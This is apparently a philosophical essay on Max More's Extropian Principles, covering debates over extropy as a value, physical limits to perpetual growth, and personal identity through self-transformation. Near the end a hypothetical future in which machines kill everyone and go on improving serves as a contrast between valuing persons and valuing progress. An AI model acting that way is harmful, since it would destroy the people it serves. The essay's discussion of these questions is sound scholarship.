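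Virey (1999), in *PHIL*, objected that if order counts only when it improves someone's life, then improving life is the fundamental value and extropy is a means to it. Virey asked why the Principles didn't say so. But if extropy is the basic value, Virey argued, More had no standard for deciding which kinds of order to increase. Virey also asked what intelligence, information, order and vitality had in common that justified using a single word for them.

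More told the list that he had been considering deriving the Principles from fewer underlying ideas, but he was reluctant because he thought this would encourage dogmatic system-building. Yudkowsky urged him to listen to those misgivings and suggested that he publish any deep philosophical justification on his own behalf.

More had put a new draft on the web by 7 March. In it, extropy became a metaphor, "loosely related to the idea of negentropy", for the attitudes and values of people who want to overcome human limits. Yudkowsky's first comment was "Never start by defining your idea as something it isn't". He moved the warning about negentropy to the end and added "through technology" near the beginning, because many people hope to overcome human limits with the help of a guru. His shortest version was "The core values associated with overcoming human limits through technology."

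Either wording rules out the coloured books, because sorting them has nothing to do with overcoming human limits. But it also makes the older definition of an extropian nonsensical, because people can hold values and act on them but can't increase a set of values as they would a quantity. In 2003 More went back to calling extropy an "extent" and used the metaphor only in his note. Extropy Institute's *Support our future*, a web page for donors, uses both in one sentence, calling extropy "a symbol for continued progress" and adding that it reflects the extent of a system's qualities.

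### Adding it up

In June 1998 Fabulich considered the rule that the right action is the one that maximizes extropy. He wrote that it would require people to kill, steal, torture or commit suicide whenever doing so raised the universe's extropy even slightly. He thought many extropians would disagree with the rule, since extropy might not be the only important thing. Another subscriber, Bryan Moss, objected that he was judging one moral theory by another. Fabulich answered that he was only reporting that extropians already thought such acts were wrong and so could not support a rule that demanded them.

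A few people did reason this way, or came close. In *Ethical Groundings*, Yudkowsky (1997) suggested defining extropy as new ideas, which he had once taken as the basic good, before he had heard of extropy. He thought that a second copy of an idea probably added no value and that only conscious minds mattered, so the goal was to increase the number of new ideas that such minds held. Because this kind of extropy has only one component, it could in principle have a maximum, if anyone knew how to count ideas. By then Yudkowsky had already moved on from this system to the Singularity.

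Bradbury (2001) went further in *EXTROPIAN MORALITY*, written on the night of 11 September 2001. He described that day's attacks as a loss of information, both in the minds of the dead and in the records of companies that might not survive. He asked extropians to set aside their personal beliefs and work out what would "maximize the production of extropic bits". Five days later, in *AI's at risk from viral memes ??*, Bradbury (2001) discussed using nuclear weapons, which he accepted would kill children, and asked how many lives extropians would sacrifice to develop technology "cleanly". One member had suggested ranking self-determination above the other goals. Another had argued that the way people reach an extropian future matters too. Bradbury replied that an advanced society could delete its memory of unpleasant methods. The subscriber Harvey Newstrom complained about posts that seemed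 to favour sacrificing innocents. In *Extropian principles*, Smigrodzki (2001) agreed, calling such views "Un-Extropian thinking".

Sandberg had warned six months earlier that people who treat extropy as fungible, so that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, may fall into a "utilitarian trap" and maximize the total with no concern for individuals. He tied extropy to each mind's own experience of growth, freedom and complexity, and left each being to maximize its own. If he and Bradbury both wanted to turn Jupiter into a giant computer and Sandberg took it by force, Bradbury would lose extropy, and the fight might spread until Sandberg had less too. This is a good argument between equals, but fear of a wider fight restrains only those who might lose it, and Bradbury's loss matters to Sandberg only if he already cares about Bradbury.

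More answered by comparing the Principles to attractors instead of axioms, with no ultimate value above them. If "increase extropy" were an axiom, an extropian could deduce the right action from it in every case, including Fabulich's terrible cases. If the Principles are attractors, then reason, freedom and self-improvement each influence a person's choices, and none derives from the others. The comparison is loose, because a physical system settles into one attractor at a time, while an extropian tries to follow all the Principles at once.

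Suppose ten people each have an intelligence score of 10 and a different way of thinking. They all choose the same brain upgrade, which raises every score to 15 and leaves them thinking alike. Total intelligence rises from 100 to 150, and the number of ways of thinking falls from ten to one. If extropy is total intelligence plus w points for each way of thinking, it changes by 50 − 9w, so it rises if w is less than about 5.6 and falls if w is more.

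More never gave a value for w, and presumably would have refused to. His 1996 definition doesn't settle whether extropy has risen or fallen here, because each person's intelligence has gone up while the culture has lost nearly all its diversity. The 1998 list omits diversity, but the conflict returns under "capacity for improvement", since More wrote in the same document that sustained progress requires differing perspectives. In a 2002 post, Bradbury wrote that a very advanced intelligence would maximize the "overall extropic vector". A vector is a list of quantities, so choosing the largest one requires first deciding how much each quantity counts.

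So More has a good reply to the charge that his philosophy commands people to maximize extropy. It has no scale for measuring extropy, and wanting more of something is different from wanting as much of it as possible. Many sensible people value both their work and their families without a formula for trading one against the other. But "seek to increase extropy" has a clear meaning only when some components rise and none falls. Otherwise, readers must supply their own weights, as Bradbury did. The rule that forbids Bradbury's conclusions is the ban on coercion under Self-Direction, which applies whether or not the Principles have an ultimate value.

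That ban doesn't help the ten people with the upgrade, because nobody is forcing them. They could ask whether it would improve their lives, as More told Virey to do with his books, or whether they would flourish, as the 2003 note suggests. Either way they would be judging extropy by some other standard, and Virey was right that the Principles should have said so.

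## Can progress be perpetual and expansion boundless?

Although extropy has no units, physicists can use energy, matter and distance to check whether a civilization could go on "advancing without end". Max More has a good case that growth can continue for the next century or so. Over a few thousand years, calculations contradict him, at least for growth at anything like today's rate.

### Why More thinks resources won't run out

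Julian Simon argued that resources depend on knowledge as much as on what is in the ground. Uranium was no use as a fuel in 1900 because nobody knew how to get energy out of it. In *Limits of Limits to Growth* (April 2024), More used copper to explain Simon's argument. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which makes it worth looking for new deposits, recycling more, designing products that need less copper and switching to other materials. More's historical example is wood. People began to worry in the 1500s that it would run out, but shipbuilders eventually switched to iron and steel, and wood became plentiful again.

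More was arguing against *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, which expected a global crisis as people demanded more from the planet. Dennis Meadows and his colleagues at MIT had built a computer model of population, food, industry, resources and pollution, and most of its runs ended in collapse before 2100. More objected that Meadows had counted only known reserves and so expected aluminium, the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, to run out in 49 years. He also cited two mathematicians who changed three of the model's parameters by 10% each and found that the population no longer collapsed.

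The physicist Tom Murphy defends the report in his 2022 article *Limits to economic growth*. He writes that Meadows's team was exploring patterns of behaviour, not making predictions, and that the world has not yet departed much from the model runs that end in collapse this century. Max More finds such claims absurd, because the standard run got population, food and pollution wrong. But by his own account, industrial output in the run with doubled resources starts to fall only in about 2035, so data from before then can't show whether that run is right.

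Prices also work only when somebody has to pay them. A factory that can dump its waste in a river for free has no reason to stop as the river gets dirtier. More recognised this in Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, where he called for liability rules that make polluters pay the full cost of their pollution. The same FAQ lists the question of whether limited resources seriously limit progress, but leaves the answer blank.

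More also believes that an economy can grow while using less material. He published an essay on this, "Peak Stuff", in his newsletter *Extropic Thoughts* in September 2024. He had already reported in the FAQ that GDP per unit of weight rose from $3.64 in 1977 to $6.52 in 1999. That is an increase of 79%, or about 2.7% a year. An economy that grew faster than that would still have used more material in total.

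Later American figures support his case better. According to strategy+business' *Pessimism dematerialized*, the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee found that American consumption of steel had fallen by 15%, aluminium by 32% and copper by 40% while the economy kept growing. McAfee had less complete data for the rest of the world, and China and India are still industrialising. Murphy adds that a country can seem to use less by importing things it once made, and cites a study that found this in Switzerland.

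### Two per cent a year

The world uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. If that rate grows by 2% a year, the number of years it takes to reach a larger power P is

t = ln(P / 20 TW) / ln 1.02

| Energy use equal to | Multiple of today's use | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 8,700 | 460 |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 1,540 |
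| 100 billion Suns, roughly the Milky Way | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 2,820 |

Murphy started from 18 terawatts and 2.3% growth and got slightly earlier dates. He pointed out that the last step is impossible, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Slower growth only postpones the problem. At 1% a year, energy use would match the Sun's output in about 3,100 years.

Earth would become uninhabitable much sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet loses heat to space only as infrared radiation. As More points out, the second law doesn't rule out growth on Earth, but the surface must get hotter to radiate more heat. Murphy calculated that with 2.3% growth the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, whatever the energy source.

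Version 3.0 had an answer to this, which was to move into space. Suppose that settlers spread out in every direction at the speed of light, c, and find resources evenly distributed. After t years they have reached a sphere of volume

V = (4/3)πc³t³

and this volume grows at a yearly rate of 3/t. The rate falls to 2% after 150 years, to 0.3% after 1,000 years and to 0.03% after 10,000. The settlers could keep up 2% growth for longer by making fuller use of places they had already reached. Eventually, though, anything that grows by a fixed percentage overtakes anything that grows with the cube of time. Exponential growth in energy and materials therefore has to end, probably within a few thousand years.

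Slower expansion probably can't be boundless either, because a civilization would eventually run out of new places to go. Astronomers discovered in the late 1990s that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), the physicists Krauss and Starkman calculated that under the simplest explanation, a constant energy in empty space, a signal sent today would never reach anything now more than about 18 billion light years away. If they are right, everything a civilization from Earth could ever collect lies inside a finite region.

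### Getting richer on the same energy

Perhaps people could keep getting richer after their energy use stopped growing, since economic growth is measured in value and a better song doesn't need more electricity. Murphy argued against this idea of continued growth in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, his account on Do the Math of a dinner conversation with an economics professor, and again in 2022.

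In the later version, Murphy supposes that half the economy consists of activities that need few physical resources, such as counselling or trading in fine art. If total output grows tenfold every century while the physical half stays the same size, physical goods make up 5% of output after one century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy become almost free. Murphy thinks this can't happen, because everyone needs food and energy, and one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that the share of income people spend on energy must eventually stop falling, and that growth must then stop too.

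Noah Smith, an economist who trained in physics, replied on his blog, Noahpinion, that air is finite, essential and free, yet nobody tries to corner the market in it. This answers the story about the buyer well, but air is free because there is far more of it than anyone wants. Energy would not be so plentiful in a world that had reached its limits.

A worse problem for Murphy's argument is that a floor under energy's share of spending doesn't stop growth. Suppose an economy produces $99 of other goods and uses $1 of energy. A century later it produces ten times as many of the other goods at the same prices, and the same amount of energy now costs $10. Energy still takes 1% of income, but people are almost ten times as rich. Growth would stop, however, if there were a limit on how much value people can get from each unit of energy.

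Greater efficiency won't extend growth very far. LED lights are already within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light, and electric motors waste only 10–20% of their energy. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) finds that past rates of productivity growth could support combined economic and population growth of 1.2% a year. Growth that lasted for millennia would have to come mainly from new kinds of goods, such as the virtual mansions that the professor at Murphy's dinner suggested.

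Robin Hanson had already worked out how valuable such goods would need to be in his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Limits To Growth*. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. There are about 10⁷⁰ atoms within a million light years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person who lived 10¹⁴⁰ times as well.

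To show how strange the richer life would be, Hanson imagined somebody at subsistence level whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income. Today's average income, about 20 times subsistence, gives a satisfaction of √20, or about 4.5. An income of 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence gives 10⁷⁰. This person would turn down a guaranteed move to today's average for one chance in 10⁶⁹ of the higher income, because that chance gives an expected satisfaction of 10, more than the guaranteed 4.5. Hanson didn't believe any experience could be so enjoyable for creatures like us.

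The economist Bryan Caplan answered on Econlib (2009) by imagining a universe that contains one person and a virtual reality machine in which anything he thinks of happens, and asked why that person's standard of living wouldn't be infinitely greater than ours. Hanson asked whether Caplan would gamble half his income on an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine. Most people surely wouldn't, which suggests that they value it highly but not infinitely.

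Hanson allowed that somebody might design creatures with stronger tastes. Extropians want to redesign themselves, so this is a gap in his argument. Smith instead expected people to alter their desires until they were happy with the world as it was, and growth would end because nobody wanted more. Someone who prefers "challenge over comfort", as More does, would presumably refuse such a change.

New ideas may not keep growth going either. The number of possible designs is effectively infinite, but Hanson argued in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* that people would eventually find useful ones astronomically more slowly. He also expected evolution to favour people who have many children despite modern habits, until population caught up with the economy and most humans or posthumans lived at subsistence level. Nick Szabo replied on his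 blog, Unenumerated (2009), that culture might prevent this by continuing to change faster than genes. If Hanson is right, total output could grow for a very long time while the average person got poorer.

After his dinner, Murphy conceded that people might go on gaining knowledge and improving their lives with fixed energy, perhaps for thousands of years, although he doubted that they could manage 2% a year. Smith thought this conceded the whole argument. Murphy did give up the claim that improvement must stop when energy use stops growing, but Hanson's calculation still rules out today's rate of growth for anyone with roughly human tastes.

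### Thinking for ever on a finite supply

The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom More quoted in version 3.0, proposed a way for life to continue for ever without increasing its energy use. In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) assumed that the universe would expand and cool for ever, and that living things could rebuild themselves to work at ever lower temperatures. They would think more slowly as they cooled.

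In Dyson's scheme the speed of thought is proportional to temperature, T, and the power needed is proportional to T². Halving the temperature makes each thought take twice as long but use half as much energy. Now let the temperature fall with time as t^(−3/4). Leaving out constants, and counting from t = 1,

total thought = ∫ t^(−3/4) dt = 4t^(1/4) − 4

total energy = ∫ t^(−3/2) dt = 2 − 2t^(−1/2)

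The first total grows without limit, while the second never reaches 2. A creature could therefore have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy. But a very cold body can't radiate heat as fast as its thinking produces it. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking for a while and then sleeping until the heat has escaped. Finite energy is still enough if the creature sleeps for longer and longer periods and cools more slowly.

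In *Life in an Open Universe*, Moss (1998) asked the extropian mailing list about Dyson's suggestion that life might have to become a large assemblage of dust grains. In the model Dyson chose, human-sized objects disappear within 10^(10²⁶) years, but small grains last for ever. Moss asked whether this meant that larger objects could not exist, or only that they would take that long to decay.

Krauss and Starkman argued that the scheme would fail much earlier. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, empty space has a tiny but fixed temperature. A creature can't stay colder than that without a refrigerator, which uses energy. It therefore needs some minimum power to think, and a finite supply of energy must run out. Sleeping longer doesn't help, because the creature's alarm clock also needs power and will eventually break. They also argued that a civilization could collect only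 a finite amount of energy even if the expansion were not accelerating.

Forgetting also uses energy. A mind with limited memory has to erase old memories to make room for new ones, and erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If T can't fall below some minimum, an energy supply E is enough for at most E / (kT ln 2) bit erasures, with T at that minimum.

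*The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson showed his central argument still holds if the creatures use analogue rather than digital computers. But it also cites him as saying that the scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. It describes a rival proposal, the omega-point theory, in which a collapsing universe allows unlimited computation before the end. Astronomers see no sign of a collapse, and the best current evidence is against both proposals.

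Even unlimited energy would not give a mind of fixed size unlimited new thoughts. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If each state determines the next and nothing from outside interferes, the mind must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps and will then repeat the same cycle forever. Chance or outside events could change the order of the states but couldn't add new ones. The extropians estimate that a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses. At one bit per synapse, the number of possible states has about 30 trillion digits, so a mind would not run out of them soon.

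Perpetual progress is harder still. If every step has to be an improvement, a mind of n bits can never return to an earlier state, so it can improve at most 2ⁿ − 1 times. To keep improving after that, it must grow. It could grow very slowly, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, but in a finite region with finite energy this growth must eventually stop. The enlarged mind also might not be the same person.

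### No limit accepted in advance

"Advancing without end" and More's 2003 phrase "without bound" are therefore probably false if he meant them literally. But people can probably go on improving themselves and their societies for longer than anyone can usefully plan, and they shouldn't accept a supposed limit until somebody has tested it. More's phrase "no limits unquestionable" fits this more modest claim well. When people questioned the limit on copper, they found more ore and some substitutes, whereas physicists have questioned the speed-of-light limit for over a century and it has held. An extropian who follows the principle of Rational Thinking should accept both results.

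Most of what More wanted for individuals doesn't require progress to be literally perpetual or expansion to be literally boundless. No law of physics forces people to age at 70, and someone who wants to live for a thousand years or become twice as intelligent doesn't need the output of a star. The limits matter much more to someone who wants as much intelligence as possible in the universe, because matter and energy are finite and whatever existing people keep for themselves can't be used to build better minds.

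## Does a person survive endless self-transformation?

A thousand-year life may be physically possible, but the person at the end of it might have very little in common with the person who began it. The Extropian Principles advocate both an open-ended lifespan and continual self-improvement. If enough improvement turns someone into a different person, the one who wanted the long life does not get it.

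In the late 1990s, Vernor Vinge noticed the difficulty when he replied to critics of his idea of the Singularity. He could imagine living for a thousand years, or ten thousand. But to live for a million or a billion, he wrote, "I would have to become something greater, ultimately something much, much greater". He didn't object to this, but he thought it made immortality a different goal from the one people had imagined.

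Extropians argued about the subject repeatedly. In *Identity, copies, and survival*, a post to their mailing list, More asked whether anyone knew how many times they had discussed it since 1991, and referred them to his doctoral dissertation. He finished the dissertation in 1995 and later put it on his blog as *The Diachronic Self* (More, 2014). "Diachronic" means extended through time.

### Half of one per cent after 500 years

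Max More built on the work of Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. Parfit held that a person consists only of a brain, a body and a series of related physical and mental events. In his view, there is no soul, and no further fact settles whether someone in the future is you.

Parfit described two relations between the mental events of a life. Psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees, consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was six, but if she remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being six, a chain of memories still links her to the child.

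For Parfit, connectedness is strong if at least half the usual number of direct links hold from one day to the next. Suppose that 90% of a person's traits survive each decade and that every trait is equally likely to disappear. The share left after t years is

C = 0.9^(t/10)

Half the traits remain after about 66 years. Someone who started with 10,000 traits would have about 52 of them after 500 years and probably none after 1,000. But this person keeps about 99.997% of their traits from one day to the next, far more than Parfit's rule requires. By that rule, the same person is still alive after 1,000 years, though perhaps nothing of the original character remains.

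Whether such a life is worth wanting is a separate question. Parfit said that connectedness and continuity both matter and that he knew of no argument that one matters more. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (More, 2014), More replied that Parfit did in fact put connectedness first, since Parfit cared no more about a future self with no direct links to him than about a stranger. If Parfit was right to feel this way, our thousand-year-old has no more reason to care about such a distant future self than about a stranger. Parfit found his view consoling because it made death seem less bad, but More had thought about it for hundreds of hours and still valued his own life as much as before.

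### Churchill's memories

More accepted Parfit's account of what a person is but thought simply counting traits gives the wrong answer. He ranked memories of facts and events lowest, ordinary beliefs just above them, and values and long-term projects highest. If a timid man with no interest in politics woke up with Churchill's memories of the war, he would not be Churchill. More thought that he himself could lose all his memories and still be Max More if enough of his other characteristics remained.

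In this theory, a person's values are their deepest commitments, together with the desires that many of their other desires support and that they would keep if they could edit their desires. More borrowed the editing test from the philosopher Stephen White, who imagined a pill that lets people add, remove or adjust any desire they have for its own sake. Even a very strong desire can fail this test. An alcoholic might want a drink more than anything else, but would use the pill to remove that desire because it conflicts with wanting to be healthy and keep a job. White thought commitments should always override other desires, while More thought people should be ready to revise even their commitments. Your "ideal self" is the person you would become if you kept the desires that pass the test and gained the abilities you want.

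More's ranking greatly changes the result. Suppose that values carry half the total weight and that 99.9% of them survive each decade, while everything else disappears at the earlier rate. Connectedness after 500 years is then about 48% instead of 0.5%, but after 100,000 years it is only 0.002%. Stable values can preserve substantial connectedness for thousands of years, but not for the lifespans that Vinge had in mind.

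More's own view, which he called Transformationism, holds that you may reasonably care about your future self more than the direct links alone would justify. You might value your life as a whole, expect to come closer to your ideal self, or have made self-transformation one of your main goals. He asked readers to imagine two futures in which they keep 40% of their present attributes. In one they have shed their faults and gained abilities they always wanted, and in the other they have lost their good nature and let their talents decay. Most people would save more money for the first future. More added that improvement gives you more reason to care about the later person but doesn't make that person any more *you*.

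He also distinguished losing traits from adding them. In *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (More, 2014), he measured connectedness by how much of the earlier person survives in the later one. Someone who has lived for centuries might still have half of their original traits, even though those are now a tiny fraction of all their traits. By this measure, Vinge's much greater being could still contain Vinge. More would have liked to keep nearly everything he valued in himself and become "magnificently grander" by adding to it.

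A trait can survive but stop mattering. Two of More's tests for whether a trait is central are how many other traits it affects and whether it prevails when they conflict. A love of painting that dominated someone's life at 40 might have almost no influence in a mind with ten thousand newer interests.

More had described an ideal of his own in "Technological Self-Transformation", an essay that Neural's *Extropy n.2* lists in a 1993 issue of the magazine. Goertzel quotes its account of Nietzsche's Übermensch, or higher human being, who in More's version is not a "blond beast and plunderer" but "will exude benevolence". The dissertation is more neutral, allowing that one person's ideal self may be kinder while another's is "more destructive or intimidating". More's theory of identity thus explains how people might survive becoming what they want to be, but not whether they should want it, which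 is a question for the Principles.

### One chance at an operation

The philosopher Raymond Martin imagined a safe, painless operation that could turn you into the person you most want to be. You can have it only once, and the more it improves you, the more of your memories you lose. Martin believed most people would choose it even if it ended their identity, and concluded that many of us "crave to be fulfilled more than we crave to be".

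In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (More, 2014), More agreed that many people would have the operation, but he thought most of them would survive it. He argued that memories matter little to survival and that nobody would design an ideal self without their own values. "Your 'values' are not your values if you would do away with them", he wrote. The patient would therefore *become* the better person. More used *replaced* for cases where most of someone's central characteristics are destroyed and new ones substituted. He accepted that this could happen to people who had weak values or disliked most of what they were.

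This is a good answer for one operation, but endless self-transformation is a long series of changes, each of which can shift the patient's values a little. Parfit described a young radical who fears becoming a contented supporter of the status quo. He might approve of every small change as it came and still be horrified now by the final result. More agreed that the radical would survive as the same person, and that he could reasonably not care about the man he would become.

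More's larger concession was that it might make little sense to value an extremely long life as a whole, because nobody can imagine what they will want in the distant future. For such lives, he took "a whole life" to mean the longest stretch of life that humans now experience.

This weakens the case for wanting to live for a billion years, but not the case for an open-ended lifespan. A person aged 900 only needs to care about the next century or so, not about being a million. The same will be true at 1,000, so nobody ever has to look forward to becoming a stranger. In this limited sense, one person can have both unlimited life and unlimited change.

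The changes must also come slowly enough. More imagined someone who has 40% of their characteristics replaced every day. After four days only 13% of the originals are left, but Parfit's rule still counts this as the same person, because more than half survive each day. More thought that a real human would fall apart under such rapid change. He proposed that identity lasts as long as people can assimilate the changes by fitting new beliefs, desires and abilities into the rest of their personality. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, written as if by a posthuman to a human, similarly reassures the reader that the change can be as gradual as growing from a baby into an adult.

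More's rule is psychologically more realistic than Parfit's, but it depends on human brains being bad at rapid change. A posthuman brain might reorganize itself completely in a second without any confusion. The resulting mind would be well integrated but could be a different person. More might reply that the first person never assimilated anything and was simply overwritten. But to distinguish assimilation from overwriting, he would need to say how much of the old personality must be present to do the assimilating.

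### Body snatchers and duplicates

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that moderate enhancement is often good but radical enhancement is not. A radical change can alter how people judge almost everything in their lives, so their satisfaction afterwards is poor evidence that they were right to choose it. His example is *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which people taken over by aliens are quite content. Agar also thinks humans can reasonably prefer human experiences and achievements, even if posthumans would find their own more valuable.

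More's theory offers a partial answer, because under it people should judge a change by the values they hold beforehand. Anyone who used this test would refuse to be taken over by the body snatchers. But people may not understand what they are approving. In a 2009 essay in The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin objects that rebuilding humanity will change even what health, wealth and long life mean, in ways that nobody can now foresee. Small, reversible steps would help, since people could try each change before deciding on the next. The radical's problem would remain, however, because someone whose values have shifted may no longer want to go back.

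The American philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that some kinds of enhancement would leave anyone to enjoy the results. In *Artificial You* (2019) she criticizes the view that a person is a pattern that can move from a brain to a computer. More writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that most transhumanists accept some form of functionalism, the theory that beliefs and desires are defined by what they do. On this theory, any system that does the same things has the same beliefs and desires, whether it is made of neurons or silicon.

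Schneider's main objection is duplication. If a computer can run one copy of your mind, ten computers can run ten copies, and you can't be ten different people. If the scan that copies your mind leaves you unharmed, you can get up and meet your upload, who would seem to be somebody else. It would be odd if killing you at that moment turned the upload into you.

Parfit replies that identity isn't what matters. One person can't be identical to two people, but each of the two can have the memories, intentions and character that make survival worth wanting. Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, proposed instead that you are whichever later person continues you most closely, if the resemblance is close enough. He imagined surgeons moving half of a dying man's brain into a new body while the old body lingers for an hour. Nozick thought it unfair for the man "to be doomed by an echo of his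 former self", and suggested that he might move to the new body when the old one dies. More treated this as a possible version of his own kind of theory. Because the person in the chair still has to die, neither reply will comfort them much.

More accepted an unusually wide range of ways for a person to get from one body to another. He thought a person could survive a transporter that takes them apart in Los Angeles and rebuilds them from new atoms in Tokyo. He also thought Francis Bacon could survive if scientists in the 24th century worked out exactly what he was like and reconstructed him. But if an identical Bacon appeared by pure chance, More would not count him as the same man. He required that the original help explain both why the later person exists and why the two are alike.

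This view also supports cryonics. In *The Terminus of the Self* (1994), More defended calling frozen people "patients" and proposed a different conception of death, based on information. Under this conception, someone could survive the end of their heartbeat and consciousness if the information that makes up their personality still existed.

*Personal Identity* (1994), a Columbia University dissertation, objects that Parfit relied on scientifically impossible examples, which can't settle what persons are in our world. More's reconstruction of Bacon is open to the same objection, since he had to suppose that future physicists would overturn quantum mechanics. The objection doesn't apply to slow change, which happens to everybody.

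### Becoming a better mind or making way for one

Suppose a woman wants a mind with her values and far greater abilities to exist in 500 years. She could try to become that mind, have herself copied into a better machine, or teach her values to a child or an AI and leave the rest to them.

| Method | What the new mind has at the start | Unbroken chain from the original? | What happens to the original |
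|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | Almost everything she had the day before | Yes | She lives through every stage |
| Exact copy that replaces her | All her traits | Yes for More, no for Schneider | She wakes up as the copy, or she dies |
| A child | Some inherited tendencies | No | She carries on with her own life |
| A machine taught her values | Her values, if the teaching works | No | It depends on what the machine and its makers do |

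Judged by the end result, gradual change may not preserve more of her than having a child would. If the child grows up to share a fifth of her traits, including most of her values, the child is much more like her than a 500-year-old self who has kept 0.5% of them. A machine built to keep her values fixed might be even more like her. Max More concluded that the continuation of our values is what matters most to us in survival. If so, she might get more of what she wants from a successor that keeps her values than from her own distant future self.

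More could answer that neither the child nor the machine continues her life. The child begins without her memories, skills, intentions or projects, so the chain breaks at once. The machine has her values but nothing else that made her a particular person. Its makers could add her memories, habits and plans one at a time until it became a copy that More's theory might count as her. He accepted that no sharp line separates becoming someone from being replaced by them.

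He still has to explain why an unbroken chain should matter so much. His main reason was that people who think of their lives as a whole can take on long projects, raise children and look forward to enjoying the results themselves. He showed that caring about continuity is reasonable, but not that everyone must care about it. Someone who cares only about improvement could reasonably prefer the machine.

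A better reason is what happens to the woman herself. If she changes gradually, she keeps her next day, which she would spend as someone with about 99.997% of her present traits. If someone kills her and leaves her work to the machine, she loses that day and every day after it, however well the machine preserves her values. Having a child doesn't take those days from her, and neither does building a machine, as long as she can go on living alongside it.

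This reason matters only to people who think her own future counts. Someone who looks only at the quality of the minds that exist in 500 years will see no difference between her slowly becoming a superior mind and someone killing her to build an equally good machine.

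## Did extropianism value persons or progress itself?

The Extropian Principles forbids killing that woman to build an equally good machine, since Max More rejected coercion even for the "good of the whole". He mostly valued progress because it is good for the persons who progress. But he also wrote that the evolution of intelligence should be kept going, and he did not always say for whose sake. Taken alone, those passages could support a much harsher philosophy.

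### Three futures

An extropian might care about the human species, about individual persons of any kind, or about the growth of intelligence for its own sake. These concerns rarely conflict in daily life, but they do in the futures described below.

| Future | Human species | People alive today | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses to become posthuman | Ends | Survive, if they change gradually enough | Continues |
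| People stay as they are and die at about 80 | Continues | Die of old age | Slows or stops |
| Machines kill everyone and go on improving | Ends | Die by violence | Continues |

More gave the human species no special moral standing. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, an essay from about 2012, he wrote that transhumanists typically judge a being by its own qualities. In this view, humans, animals, cyborgs, machine intelligences and aliens have similar moral status if they have similar levels of sapience (roughly, the ability to reason), sentience (the ability to feel) and personhood.

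The person-centred and process-centred readings both favour the future in which everyone chooses to become posthuman, but they differ on the other two futures. On the process-centred reading, murderous machines that keep improving are better than ordinary people who don't, because what matters is the growth of intelligence. The machines are far worse on the person-centred reading, at least for anyone who values each person separately. Someone who simply added up good lives might accept the killing, because the machines could be persons too, and a great many of them could live very well.

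### The case for persons

The best evidence that More valued each person separately is in the principle of Self-Direction. In version 3.0, he wrote that "other persons have their own lives, purposes, and values", and that extropians should therefore look for solutions that benefit everyone involved. His ban on coercion has no exception for progress. Increasing the amount of intelligence in the universe is an obvious candidate for the "good of the whole", and someone who valued that above everything else would have to allow coercion whenever it helped.

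More also treated technology, law and government as means. In 2004 he told the mailing list that extropians, being individualists, treat governments and markets as tools for advancing humanity and transhumanity. This answers a suspicion that Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, raised in an editorial in SPIN magazine. Lanier wrote that extropians "think outside of the human framework". In his view, someone who sees the economy as a program with a life of its own may start to treat it as the equal of a person, or even as more deserving than people because it contains them.

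This rules out the economy as an end in itself, but not progress. Someone who wanted only more intelligence could also regard governments and computers as means, and More listed the ends in version 3.0 as "happiness and progress".

His attitude to death is better evidence of what he valued. In *From Human to Posthuman*, an essay from the 1990s, More called the conquest of ageing and death the "most urgent, worthy quest of our time". Progress alone would not require it. Natural selection produced human intelligence although every individual died along the way, and a process that replaced each generation with a slightly cleverer one could continue without curing anybody. More did complain that ageing wastes experience, which matters to progress as well as to the person who ages. But he also wrote that ageing and death victimize all humans, and in the later essay he listed improvement as only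 one of five abilities that death ends, explaining that death is bad because it stops us being able "to experience, to create, to explore, to improve, to live".

The posthumans he looked forward to were also individuals. In version 2.6 More called them "persons of unprecedented physical, intellectual, and psychological capacity".

### Like a childhood or like a rocket

Other passages present human beings as only the latest form of an advancing intelligence. More wrote in the introduction to version 3.0 that humanity is "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". Similarly, his 1990 definition of transhumanism includes the aim of continuing and accelerating "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form".

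Under Perpetual Progress, More traces this evolution from molecules that copy themselves, through single-celled creatures that react to chemicals and animals that perceive their surroundings, to conscious learning with the neocortex, the most recently evolved part of the brain. Extropians want to "sustain and quicken" the process. More was even blunter in *From Human to Posthuman*, where he declared that "life and intelligence should never stagnate".

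If humanity is a transitory stage, humans might become posthuman themselves, or something else might replace them. More's next sentence in version 3.0 suggests the first, because he wants to accelerate "our move from human to a transhuman or posthuman condition". In *From Human to Posthuman* he likewise named "our own expansion" as the goal immediately before calling humanity a temporary stage. "Our" could include descendants who replace us, so the wording suggests that he valued persons but doesn't settle the question.

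Evolutionary history alone gives nobody a reason to value the process. Some animals evolved large brains, while bacteria have thrived for billions of years without brains. Even if evolution did tend towards intelligence, it wouldn't follow that people ought to help it along.

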